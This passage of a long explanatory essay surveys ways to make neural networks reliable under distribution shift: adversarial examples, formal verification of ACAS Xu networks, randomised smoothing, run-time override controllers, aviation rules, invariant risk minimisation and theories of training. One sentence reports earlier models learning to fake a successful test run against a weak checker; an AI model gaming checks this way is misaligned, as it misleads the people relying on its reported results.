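The network is right about every point only if every αᵢ is between 0.59 and 1. A random point in hundreds of dimensions has its length spread over all the axes, so the sum depends mostly on the average αᵢ. If that average is 0.8, the sum is about 0.8 for inner points and 1.35 for outer ones, and the network classifies both correctly. But if one axis has αᵢ = 1.2, the sum for the inner point on that axis is 1.2, and the network calls it "outer". Random points almost never fall close to a single axis, but an attacker can choose one that does. Ten million correct answers on random points establish a very low error rate, but they cannot rule out such a point.

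Adversarial training reduces the problem by searching for harmful alterations during training and teaching the network the right answers to them. Fooling a network trained this way on handwritten digits took changes that people could see, such as erasing part of a 9 to make a 7. Gaziv and colleagues found that images altered to fool such networks also changed the judgements of people who saw them for less than a second. The essay takes this as a sign that better training may remove the squiggles. Commenters objected that adversarial training protects only against the kinds of alteration someone thought to include. A failed search for harmful alterations also does not prove that none exist, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many defences of this kind.

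### Proof by splitting into cases

Verification covers every input in a region, including those no tester would try. It starts from a specification, which here consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition the outputs must then meet. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the first condition but whose output breaks the second.

The earlier network for "exactly one feature is present" makes a small example:

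g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.5

Suppose we want to prove that g never exceeds 0.6 when both inputs are between 0 and 1.

1. **Bound the output.** The first unit's output is between 0 and 2, and the second's is between 0 and 1. The output of g is therefore at most 2 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.5. This bound is too loose, because no single input gives the first unit its highest value and the second its lowest.
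2. **Split the undecided units.** The sum entering the first unit is never negative, so that unit needs no split. The second unit can be off or on.
3. **Check each case.** If the second unit is off, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, so g is at most 0.5. If it is on, g equals 1.5 − (x₁ + x₂), and x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, so g is again at most 0.5.

This proves the claim for infinitely many inputs. If the claimed limit had been 0.4, the search would have found a counterexample such as (0.5, 0.5), where g is 0.5.

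In each case the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard software handles quickly, but 300 undecided units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Practical verifiers rely on good bounds to settle most units without splitting them into cases.

### Collision-avoidance networks for aircraft

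Katz and colleagues applied their verifier, Reluplex, to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had used a table of over 2 gigabytes to look up whether an aircraft should turn. Its engineers replaced the table with 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system follows the one with the lowest score.

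Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a wrong answer between the tested points. Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications with exact numbers. Under one of them, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. Reluplex proved in just under eight hours that all 42 networks covered by this specification satisfy it.

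Reluplex avoids most of the splitting by letting a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input during the search for a counterexample, then repairing the inconsistency. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough that the others didn't need to be split. Even so, checking one specification on 41 networks took a total of more than four days of computing, and the check timed out on four more networks.

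Another specification did not hold. When the previous advice was a weak left turn and the vertical separation between the aircraft was large, one network was supposed to output either the same advice or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which it output neither. This confirmed a fault that had appeared in simulations, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

These proofs cover only the advice given in particular situations. A proof that the aircraft will avoid each other would also need to describe how both aircraft move. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so Katz and colleagues did not claim that its answers were mathematically certain.

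### Network verification in 2026

Verifiers have improved a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, replaces each undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it, passes the resulting bounds through the network, and splits units where the bounds are too loose. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows some of its results, where "solved" means that it found either a proof or a counterexample.

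| Network's task | Parameters | What the verifier had to prove | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice meets the ten specifications | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Predictions stay in range or move in the right direction as sensor readings change | 62 of 62 |
| Running a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted settings nearly satisfy physical limits | 68 of 69 |
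| Sorting photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes leave the answer unchanged | 160 of 200 |
| Sorting ImageNet photographs | 138 million | Small changes to one or more pixels leave the answer unchanged | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Verification is easier if the specification allows only small changes to the input, because most units then stay on or stay off across all the allowed inputs. The main test of verification on transformers used image networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, a simplified design and about 60% accuracy on ordinary images. GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, has more than a thousand times as many parameters.

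Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network, trained to resist changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel, classified 83.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of the answers were right and would stay right under any such change. For changes of up to 8 levels, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. A wider network than the first classified 85.4% of ordinary images correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.3%, partly because the verifier ran out of time on more images.

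### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks too large to verify exactly, but it changes how they answer. To classify an image, the software adds random noise to many copies of it, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the noise added to each follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the more common answer with probability p. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed answer stays the same for every image within a distance of

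R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. A share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst network consistent with p, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the image a distance d towards that boundary, the probability of the original answer falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). At d = 1 it falls from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority, and at d = 1.16 it reaches 50%. The proof holds for networks of any design or size.

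The software has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Here sampling can support a claim about every nearby image, because the software generates the noise itself and the theorem covers all shifts of that noise. However, the number of noisy copies needed rises steeply with the radius. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. Doubling that radius would take about 16 million copies, all with the same answer.

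A distance of 1 can change one pixel from black to white, 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. If the attacker spreads a distance of 1.16 evenly over a standard ImageNet image, each value changes by less than one level. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

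This distance has little to do with what an image means. Brightening a photograph by 10 levels moves it about 15 units, far outside the guarantee, although it still shows the same thing. But adding a faint spot of 10 by 10 pixels to a scan could move it by less than 1 unit, and that spot might be the tumour a doctor is looking for. The guarantee would then ensure that the network gives the same answer with or without the tumour. Zhao also warns that a robustness guarantee may assume changes that have little to do with natural shifts, such as a new scanner.

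### What a specification can express

The requirement that aircraft stay 500 feet apart can be written as a formula because instruments measure distance. Nobody can yet write a formula for giving a patient the right treatment, which depends on how the patient would respond to each option and which risks the patient is willing to take. A medical record contains neither. A hospital can specify parts of the task, such as a maximum dose and a ban on drugs to which the patient is allergic, but a network could meet both conditions and still choose the wrong drug every time.

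Engineers who can write a formal specification may still write the wrong one. One ACAS Xu specification required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. 35 of the 36 networks violated it. Engineers then judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice and so may keep recommending a turn for a while.

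Language is harder still. One of the competition's benchmarks uses filters for chatbots, including one that recognises medical questions that could lead to harmful advice. The benchmark's developers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into points in 30 dimensions, and drew the smallest box that contained them. The verifier then had to prove that a small network gives every point in the box the same class, or find a point where it does not. The winner solved all 1,080 problems, but in 662 of them it found such a point. Those points may not correspond to any real sentence, and a rewording the developers did not think of may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the points.

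### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to extend proof to more capable systems. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

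The main objection is that the world model may be inaccurate. If the verifier proves that the probability of harm in the model is at most ε, and the real probability of any outcome differs from the model's by at most η, then the real probability of harm is at most ε + η. Even if the proof makes ε tiny, only observation can show that η is small. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and that the most worrying threats, such as those involving biology, are far too complex to model or measure with the necessary accuracy.

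Supporters reply that a model need not be exact if it allows for a wide enough range of conditions. A proof about a car can cover any braking strength between two limits, so nobody needs to know the exact friction of the road. Monitors can also compare the model's predictions with events and switch the car to a safe mode when the two don't match. This answers the objection well for machines with a limited job and well-understood physics. It is much less convincing for a chatbot that advises millions of people, because nobody has a model of how they will act on the advice or a formula that defines which results are acceptable.

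The verifier can examine each plan the network produces and reject any for which it finds no proof of safety. The proposal therefore does not require a proof about the network's weights, which addresses another objection, that verifiers cannot handle networks as large as the leading language models.

### Checking each answer

For some tasks, an answer is much easier to check than to find. If a network factors 8,633 as 89 times 97, one multiplication shows whether the answer is right, regardless of how the network was trained or whether the number resembles its training data. Distribution shift may lower the share of useful answers, but wrong answers will still fail the check.

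Readers can also check some mathematical proofs without trusting the model that wrote them. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, a small program called the kernel checks every step. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. For the results with Lean proofs, readers need to trust the kernel but not the model. They also need to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, since a model could prove a weaker statement than the one in the title.

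The verification competition's organisers checked each counterexample by running the network on it. They had no such simple test for a verifier's claim that no counterexample exists, so they could catch a false claim only if another tool found a counterexample or the benchmark's designers had hidden one. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer; the winner gave one. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had used Anthropic's Claude to write the code over two months. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check, which would make it less important who or what wrote the tool.

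Answer checking suits decisions where software can test every requirement before anyone acts, such as whether a timetable has clashes or a circuit design computes the right function. Computer code is an intermediate case because tests cover only some inputs, and models can learn to exploit a weak checker, as the earlier models did when they learned to fake a successful test run. A diagnosis can't be checked this way, because a doctor who could quickly confirm it from the record would have little need for the network.

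### Controllers that override a network

When a network controls a machine, a simple program can check every action before the machine carries it out. Engineers call this run-time assurance. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes an influential version, in which a complicated controller operates the machine as long as a simple, verified controller could still bring it to safety.

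Suppose a network drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and a program checks the network ten times a second. In the worst case, the network accelerates at 3 metres per second squared until the next check. The car then travels 2.0 metres, reaches 20.3 metres per second and needs another 20.3²/(2 × 5) = 41.2 metres to stop. The program therefore lets the network continue only if the obstacle is at least 43.3 metres away, and otherwise applies the brakes. Whenever the network is allowed to continue, braking at the next check will still stop the car in time, and the proof of this does not depend on the network's weights.

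The proof assumes that the car measures the distance correctly and that its brakes work as expected. If another network estimates the distance from camera images, an adversarial example or an unfamiliar obstacle can defeat the override. A safe action must also be available at every moment. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying. An override that intervenes too readily can also make the machine useless, or cause accidents by braking in traffic.

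### Aviation rules for learned components

Aviation authorities normally require developers of safety-critical software to trace every part of the code to a written requirement and show that it meets that requirement. Developers cannot trace a network's weights this way, because no single weight implements a requirement. The usual target for failures that could destroy an airliner is less than one per billion flight hours, which is far too low a rate for testing alone to demonstrate.

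The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in adapting these rules. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, it asks developers to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training data cover them, and provide evidence that the network generalises and remains stable under small changes. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, and leaves more independent systems for later. In November 2025 EASA opened a public consultation on its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation.

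The US Federal Aviation Administration published a *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed after approval, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service, and favours starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. At the end of 2025, neither agency had general binding rules for approving networks in the most safety-critical functions, so applicants still had to agree with the regulator on what evidence would be enough for each project.

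## Could networks be trained to track causes rather than correlations?

Proofs and checks can block some wrong answers, but they don't make a network right more often when its inputs change. Some researchers hope to do that by training networks to rely on what causes the right answer and ignore features that only tend to accompany it, such as the grass beside Pomerleau's roads.

### Coloured digits

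In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built a small test of this idea from the MNIST handwritten digits. They labelled each image 1 if the digit was 5 or more and 0 otherwise, then reversed a random quarter of the labels. They then coloured the images, usually red for label 1 and green for label 0.

The training data came from two environments, meaning sources or conditions of collection. The colour disagreed with the label in 20% of images in one environment and 10% in the other, but in 90% of images in the test environment. A rule that follows the digit's shape is wrong 25% of the time in all three. Following the colour instead lowers the error rate to 15% in training but raises it to 90% in the test.

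When the images were made, the shape determined the label, apart from the random reversals, and the label then influenced the colour. Changing the colouring rule alters only the last step, so P(label | shape) stays the same while P(label | colour) changes.

| Training method | Error in the training environments | Error after the colours reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.6% | 82.9% |
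| Invariant risk minimisation | 29.2% | 33.1% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| Best possible without using colour | 25% | 25% |

The network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour. Its training error was slightly below 15%, presumably because it also memorised some labels. The method designed to ignore colour did far better after the reversal but made more than twice as many errors before it, so ordinary training would have been the right choice if the colours had never reversed.

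Relying on causes protects a network only if the causal relation stays the same. If someone decided to label only digits of 7 or more as 1, the shape rule would fail too.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which need different kinds of evidence.

Two things are associated when they tend to occur together. For example, 85% of red images in the pooled training data have the label 1. Anyone with enough examples from the same source can estimate this figure.

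Intervention concerns what happens when somebody imposes a change. If we paint randomly chosen images red, only about half of them will have the label 1, because paint doesn't alter labels. In symbols, P(label 1 | red) is 85% but P(label 1 | do(red)) is 50%. Data on colours and labels alone cannot reveal the second figure, since

P(label) × P(colour | label) = P(colour) × P(label | colour).

The left side describes a world where labels influence colours, and the right side describes one where colours influence labels. Both fit the data equally well, so choosing between them requires an experiment or an assumption about what causes what. The hospital with the asthma patients had the same problem with its records.

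Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case under a different action. Suppose that in a large randomised trial, half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who do not take it. The drug may make no difference to anybody, or it may cure every patient who would otherwise have stayed ill and stop every other patient from recovering. A patient who recovered with the drug would also have recovered without it in the first case, but not in the second. Even an unlimited trial cannot distinguish the two cases, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it. Distinguishing them requires further assumptions about how the drug acts on individuals.

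### One predictor for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to find stable relations without knowing in advance which features are causes. It splits a network into a representation, which converts each input into numbers, and a predictor, which uses those numbers to answer. IRM looks for representations on which a single predictor is the best possible in every training environment, and selects the one with the lowest total error.

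For the coloured digits, a predictor that receives only the colour should give a red image an 80% chance of having the label 1 in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single colour-based predictor is best in both. A predictor that receives only the shape should give the label that matches the shape a 75% chance in both environments, so only shape passes.

Searching for such representations exactly is too difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

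Σ [ R_e + λ × (slope of R_e)² ].

The sum runs over the environments, and R_e is the risk in environment e. The slope measures how R_e would change if we multiplied the network's output by a number slightly above 1. If the output is already the best for that environment, rescaling it cannot lower R_e, so the slope is zero.

If we code each shape, colour and label as +1 or −1, the best single predictor from colour is 0.7 × colour. Its squared errors in the two environments add up to 1.02, and its slopes are 0.14 and −0.14, so its total loss is 1.02 + 0.039λ. The best predictor from shape, 0.5 × shape, has squared errors that add up to 1.50 and slopes of zero. The shape predictor therefore has the lower total loss only if λ is above about 12. But the colour predictor is more accurate on held-out images from the training environments, so a developer who chose λ by testing on those images would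 set it to zero. To see that λ should be higher, she needs images from a further environment where colour is related differently to the label.

### DomainBed and the failures of IRM

Many specialised methods followed, and most were reported to beat ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, compared them using software called DomainBed. It tuned every method in the same way on seven image collections, each drawn from several sources, and tested it on a source left out of training. Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any of the specialised methods.

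The original IRM paper gives one likely explanation. If some function labels every input correctly in every environment, ordinary training on enough varied data can also find it, because unstable features aren't needed to predict the labels. People label photographs by looking at them, so the picture almost determines the label. But in the coloured digits, a quarter of the labels contradict the shape, so colour helps predict them.

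Theoretical work has also shown that IRM can discard a feature only if its relation to the label varies between training environments. If the colour had disagreed with the label in 15% of images in both environments, a predictor that used colour would have passed the test and had a lower error than one that used only shape.

The original guarantee covers only linear models, and it needs many environments. For inputs of d numbers and a representation with r independent directions, there must be more than

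d − r + d/r

of them, and they must differ in enough ways. The coloured digits have 392 numbers each, so with r = 1 a linear model would need more than 783 environments. IRM managed with two in practice, but no theorem explains why. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed that with nonlinear models the method can fail badly unless the test data resemble the training data, which defeats its purpose.

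The penalty also has a loophole. Suppose only 10% of the labels contradict the shape. The predictor

0.625 × shape + 0.331 × colour

has a slope of zero in both training environments, although it plainly uses colour. Its squared errors there are 0.30 and 0.24, against 0.36 for the best predictor from shape alone, so the penalised loss prefers it. If the colour then disagrees with the label in 90% of images, its error rises to 0.76. Its yes-or-no answers would still follow the shape in this example, but its outputs would no longer be reliable as measures of confidence. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of the practical method on other versions of the coloured digits. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a similar task on which the original IRM code never beat ordinary training, whichever way the researchers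 divided the data into environments. A network trained on grey images solved that task perfectly.

### Hiding shifts from a detector

IRM requires someone to sort the training data into environments, which is awkward when conditions change gradually, as daylight does. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) instead uses only the order in which the data were collected. It trains a network to do its task while making its internal features look as if they all came from one unchanging source.

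Training uses a shift detector that, much like conformal prediction, ranks each new example by how unusual its features are among the earlier ones. The detector bets imaginary money on these ranks. If the source of the examples is constant, no betting strategy can be expected to profit, and the chance that the detector's capital ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. A large gain is therefore good evidence of a shift, and training penalises the network for the detector's gains.

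Majumdar tested this on two-dimensional points, coloured digits and a simulated robot that puts a block in a bowl. In all three, ordinary training did much worse after the shift, but his method kept most of its performance. On the digits it roughly matched IRM without being told when the colouring changed.

These experiments are small, and their results depend on the settings. On the two-dimensional task, the best possible accuracy without the misleading feature is 75%. Majumdar's main result comes close to this, but when he varied the settings, average test accuracy ranged from 51% to 72%. In that comparison, the settings used for the main result averaged only 63%.

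The method also cannot remove a dependence that never shows up in the training data. The tables and bowls in the robot's training data varied only in their amounts of blue and green. Majumdar points out that a network could learn to ignore those variations and still fail when the amount of red changes.

### What an agent that copes with every shift must have learned

These methods might be poor ways to learn causes, or learning causes might be unnecessary. Richens and Everitt (2024) address the second possibility in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, with a theorem about any agent, however it was trained.

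The theorem concerns an agent that observes part of its surroundings and makes a decision, which earns a score. The agent's regret is the difference between the best possible expected score and its own. The theorem considers changes that set or transform one variable without regard to the others, such as painting every image red, and all random mixtures of such changes. If the agent has zero regret under all of them, the complete causal model of everything that influences the score, including variables the agent cannot observe, can be recovered from its decisions. If its regret is small, the recovered model is approximate and may miss weak causal links, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

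The proof recovers the model by finding the points where the agent's best guess switches. Suppose an agent must guess the label of a coloured digit without seeing the image, knowing only how we produced it. In a share r of cases we force the label to be 0. In the others we force the digit to be 5 or more, and the label is then 1 with unknown probability q. The label is therefore 1 with probability (1 − r)q, and the best guess switches from 1 to 0 when this falls below one half. If the agent switches at r = 1/3, q must be 0.75. If we instead force the colour to be red or green, the agent switches as soon as r rises above zero, so q is 0.5 for both colours and colour has no effect on the label.

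The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the outcome it is scored on. It therefore covers diagnosis but not treatment, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect the outcome. The theorem also requires the best decision to depend on the surroundings, and it excludes a negligible set of finely balanced cases. It allows the agent to be told which change has occurred. An agent that copes without being told has a harder task, so it must have learned at least as much.

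It is partly fair to object that an agent that responds correctly to every intervention has causal knowledge almost by definition. But the agent makes only one kind of decision for one kind of score, and it is not obvious that those decisions contain information about the relations among hidden variables. In practice, the theorem also means that if the training data leave the causal relations undetermined, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these changes.

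The theorem does not establish that any existing network has a causal model. Nobody has shown that a language model or image network has low regret under such a wide range of changes, and good scores on several shifted tests are far from enough to show it. Even for an agent that meets this condition, the theorem shows only that its decisions contain the causal information. The network need not store anything like a causal diagram or use one to make decisions.

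### General agents and world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. A world model here means an estimate of the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state. The agent must pursue goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of success on each must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine every such probability to within

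√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

We can estimate the probability P that an action taken in a given state leads to a certain outcome by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to try the action 100 times in that state. It achieves the first goal if the outcome occurs at most k times, and the second if the outcome occurs more than k times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so if its choice changes when k reaches about 70, P must be about 0.7.

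With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when P is 0.5 and at most 0.0047 when P is 0.001. The second limit is almost five times P itself, so an agent can be competent in this sense and still be badly wrong about rare outcomes, which matter most in many difficult decisions.

The proof assumes a finite world with fixed rules, where the agent sees the full state and can eventually reach any state from any other. In a simulated world of 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose at random, and to less general agents.

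The result does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to identify the best action, but does not need to estimate how likely each outcome is. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices may reveal nothing about those probabilities.

The term "world model" can also suggest too much. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use it for anything from learned simulators to video generators. In the theorem, it means accurate prediction of the next state. Vafa's orbit model achieved this without recovering Newton's law. Accurate prediction of the next state also does not settle which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

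### Experiments, and a check on what the network learned

To track causes, a network needs training data that includes either examples from environments that differ in the features likely to change in use, or the results of experiments. Better training methods alone will not supply this information. A robot can experiment by acting. A hospital can vary a treatment at random when doctors don't know which option is better, but it cannot send high-risk patients home as an experiment. Language models are a partial exception to the limits of data collected without experimenting, because their training text includes reports of other people's experiments. Richens and Everitt note that such models score well on tests of causal reasoning, and that researchers disagree about whether they do so by reasoning causally.

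Developers would also need a way to check which causal model a network has learned. In principle, they could use the method in the proofs, which recovers the model by querying the agent. Richens and Everitt tried this on simulated agents in worlds with two hidden yes-or-no variables, where they already knew the correct model. Larger systems have too many possible interventions to test them all. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each of which we can leave alone, set to yes or set to no, there are about 3.5 billion combinations.

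A more practical check is to have the network predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. Correct predictions for a few experiments would not confirm the whole model, so developers should test the interventions that the network will be used to decide on. For example, a hospital that plans to let a network decide who gets a drug needs to test the network's predictions against a trial of that drug.

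## Could behaviour on new inputs be predicted from the training process or the learned weights?

A developer who checks a network's predictions against experiments learns only about the inputs and actions she tries. But she also knows the network's design, data and training method, and she can record every weight at every step of training. Some researchers are trying to use this information to develop a theory of training that predicts what kind of network will result. Others are trying to work out from a trained network's weights what procedure it runs. In principle, either approach could let her predict the network's answers to inputs that nobody has tried.

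### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, fourteen researchers argued that a theory of training is starting to take shape. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call it learning mechanics, after the branch of physics that explains how forces move objects. They cite five bodies of work:

1. **Solvable cases.** For some simplified networks, theorists can calculate the whole course of training. A network with several layers but no ReLU, for example, learns the strongest relations between inputs and outputs first and the weaker ones later.
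2. **Limits.** The mathematics often becomes simpler for networks with infinitely many units per layer, just as the gas laws are simpler than the motions of individual molecules.
3. **Empirical laws.** Some overall measurements of a network follow simple formulas.
4. **Training settings.** Theorists have worked out how some settings should change with a network's width, so developers can tune the step size on a small network and use it on a large one.
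5. **Universal behaviour.** Networks of different designs often learn similar things. Image generators of different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The best-known empirical laws are scaling laws. Within one family of networks, the loss on held-out data falls as a power law in the amount of computation, the amount of data and the number of parameters. In a power law, every tenfold increase multiplies the loss by the same factor. If ten times as much computation lowers the loss from 4.0 to 3.6, a hundred times as much should lower it to 3.24. Developers can therefore use small models to forecast the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it. Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law, and nobody can yet use theory to calculate the exponent reliably from the data and the network's design.

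Theorists can explain some other laws. Suppose that along one direction in the space of weights, the loss is ½sw², where w is the distance from the minimum and s is the sharpness of the curve. A step of gradient descent with step size η replaces w with (1 − ηs)w. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies w by −0.5 if s = 15, so w shrinks, and by −1.5 if s = 25, so w grows. The boundary is s = 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train real networks on the full data at every step, the greatest sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and stays there. Beyond that value the weights oscillate more and more widely, which pushes them towards flatter regions.

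All these predictions concern overall quantities. Simon and colleagues want accurate predictions of average behaviour, not limits on the worst case, and they compare a theory that described everything to a map as large as the world. Predicting averages is reasonable for planning a training run, but it leaves out the rare cases that make a decision difficult. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to an unusual kind of text, and a model's loss on those tokens is 12 instead of 2. This raises the average loss by only 0.001, much less than the 0.03 by which a forecast accurate to 1% could be wrong.

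A rule that held for every network would also hold for the next one, but networks trained in nearly the same way can behave differently on new inputs. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds scored nearly the same on ordinary images but very differently on pixelated ones. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that the similarity between networks' internal representations depends on how researchers measure it.

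*Quick Paper Review*, a critical post about the paper, finds the case that a theory is possible stronger than the case that a useful one is. It argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained known facts, and that the main exception, the rule for adjusting settings as a network's width changes, can also be found by experiment or from a simple toy model. It adds that learning mechanics isn't meant to explain the procedure in any particular network, so nobody could use it to audit one.

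A commenter on the review argued instead that sophisticated theories of training have achieved so little with large models because a theory of data is missing. The reviewer replied that the need to take data into account was already clear in 2016, when networks were shown to be able to fit random labels. Simon and colleagues say that we need theories of both training and data. This seems right, but it makes the task much harder, since nobody has a mathematical description of the structure in ordinary text or photographs.

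### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, tries to predict which of several solutions a learner will find. It replaces gradient descent with an idealised Bayesian learner, which gives every setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits the data. For each region of weight space, the theory calculates a free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

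Here n is the number of training examples, L is the lowest average training loss in the region, and λ is the region's learning coefficient. The learner gives each region a probability proportional to e^(−F), so the region with the lowest free energy F gets nearly all the probability.

The learning coefficient makes one form of the volume hypothesis precise by measuring how quickly the volume of good solutions shrinks as we demand a better fit. If the volume of weight settings with a loss within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ, then λ is the learning coefficient. For one weight with a loss of w², making ε a hundred times smaller makes the range of acceptable weights ten times smaller, so λ is 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, which is flatter near zero, the range becomes only about three times smaller, and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. With a million parameters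 and a loss that curves upwards like w² in every direction, λ would be 500,000, but a network in which many changes to the weights cancel out can have a far lower value.

Suppose region U has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 5, while region V has a slightly lower loss of 0.10 but λ = 20.

| Training examples | Free energy of U | Free energy of V |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 145 | 238 |
| 14,400 | 1,632 | 1,632 |
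| 100,000 | 11,058 | 10,230 |

With few examples, the learner settles on the simpler solution in U. At about 14,400 examples, it switches abruptly to the solution in V, because its better fit now outweighs its greater complexity. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares such switches to phase transitions in physics.

Hoogland hopes to predict how training data shape a network's internal structure, and how that structure shapes its behaviour in use. Developers could then choose data that lead to the behaviour they want, and distinguish two models that behave alike in training but differently afterwards. The formula shows how this might work. If two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower λ is more probable by a factor of n, the number of training examples, raised to the difference in λ. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 2, the odds are 100 million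 to one. A theory that could make this comparison between "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" would have predicted the failure in CoinRun. But somebody would first have to identify both solutions and measure λ for each, and the formula contains no information about what either solution does on new inputs.

Real training also isn't Bayesian. In Peleg and Hein's digit experiment, networks trained in the ordinary way did much better on new images than random networks that fitted the training data equally well. Hoogland acknowledges this gap and proposes to test the theory's predictions on ordinarily trained networks.

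The post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects that the formula might be inaccurate for real networks even if training were exactly Bayesian. The formula is correct for a fixed network as the number of examples goes to infinity, but real networks have a huge number of parameters and limited data. In the worst case, the number of examples needed for it to be accurate could grow exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

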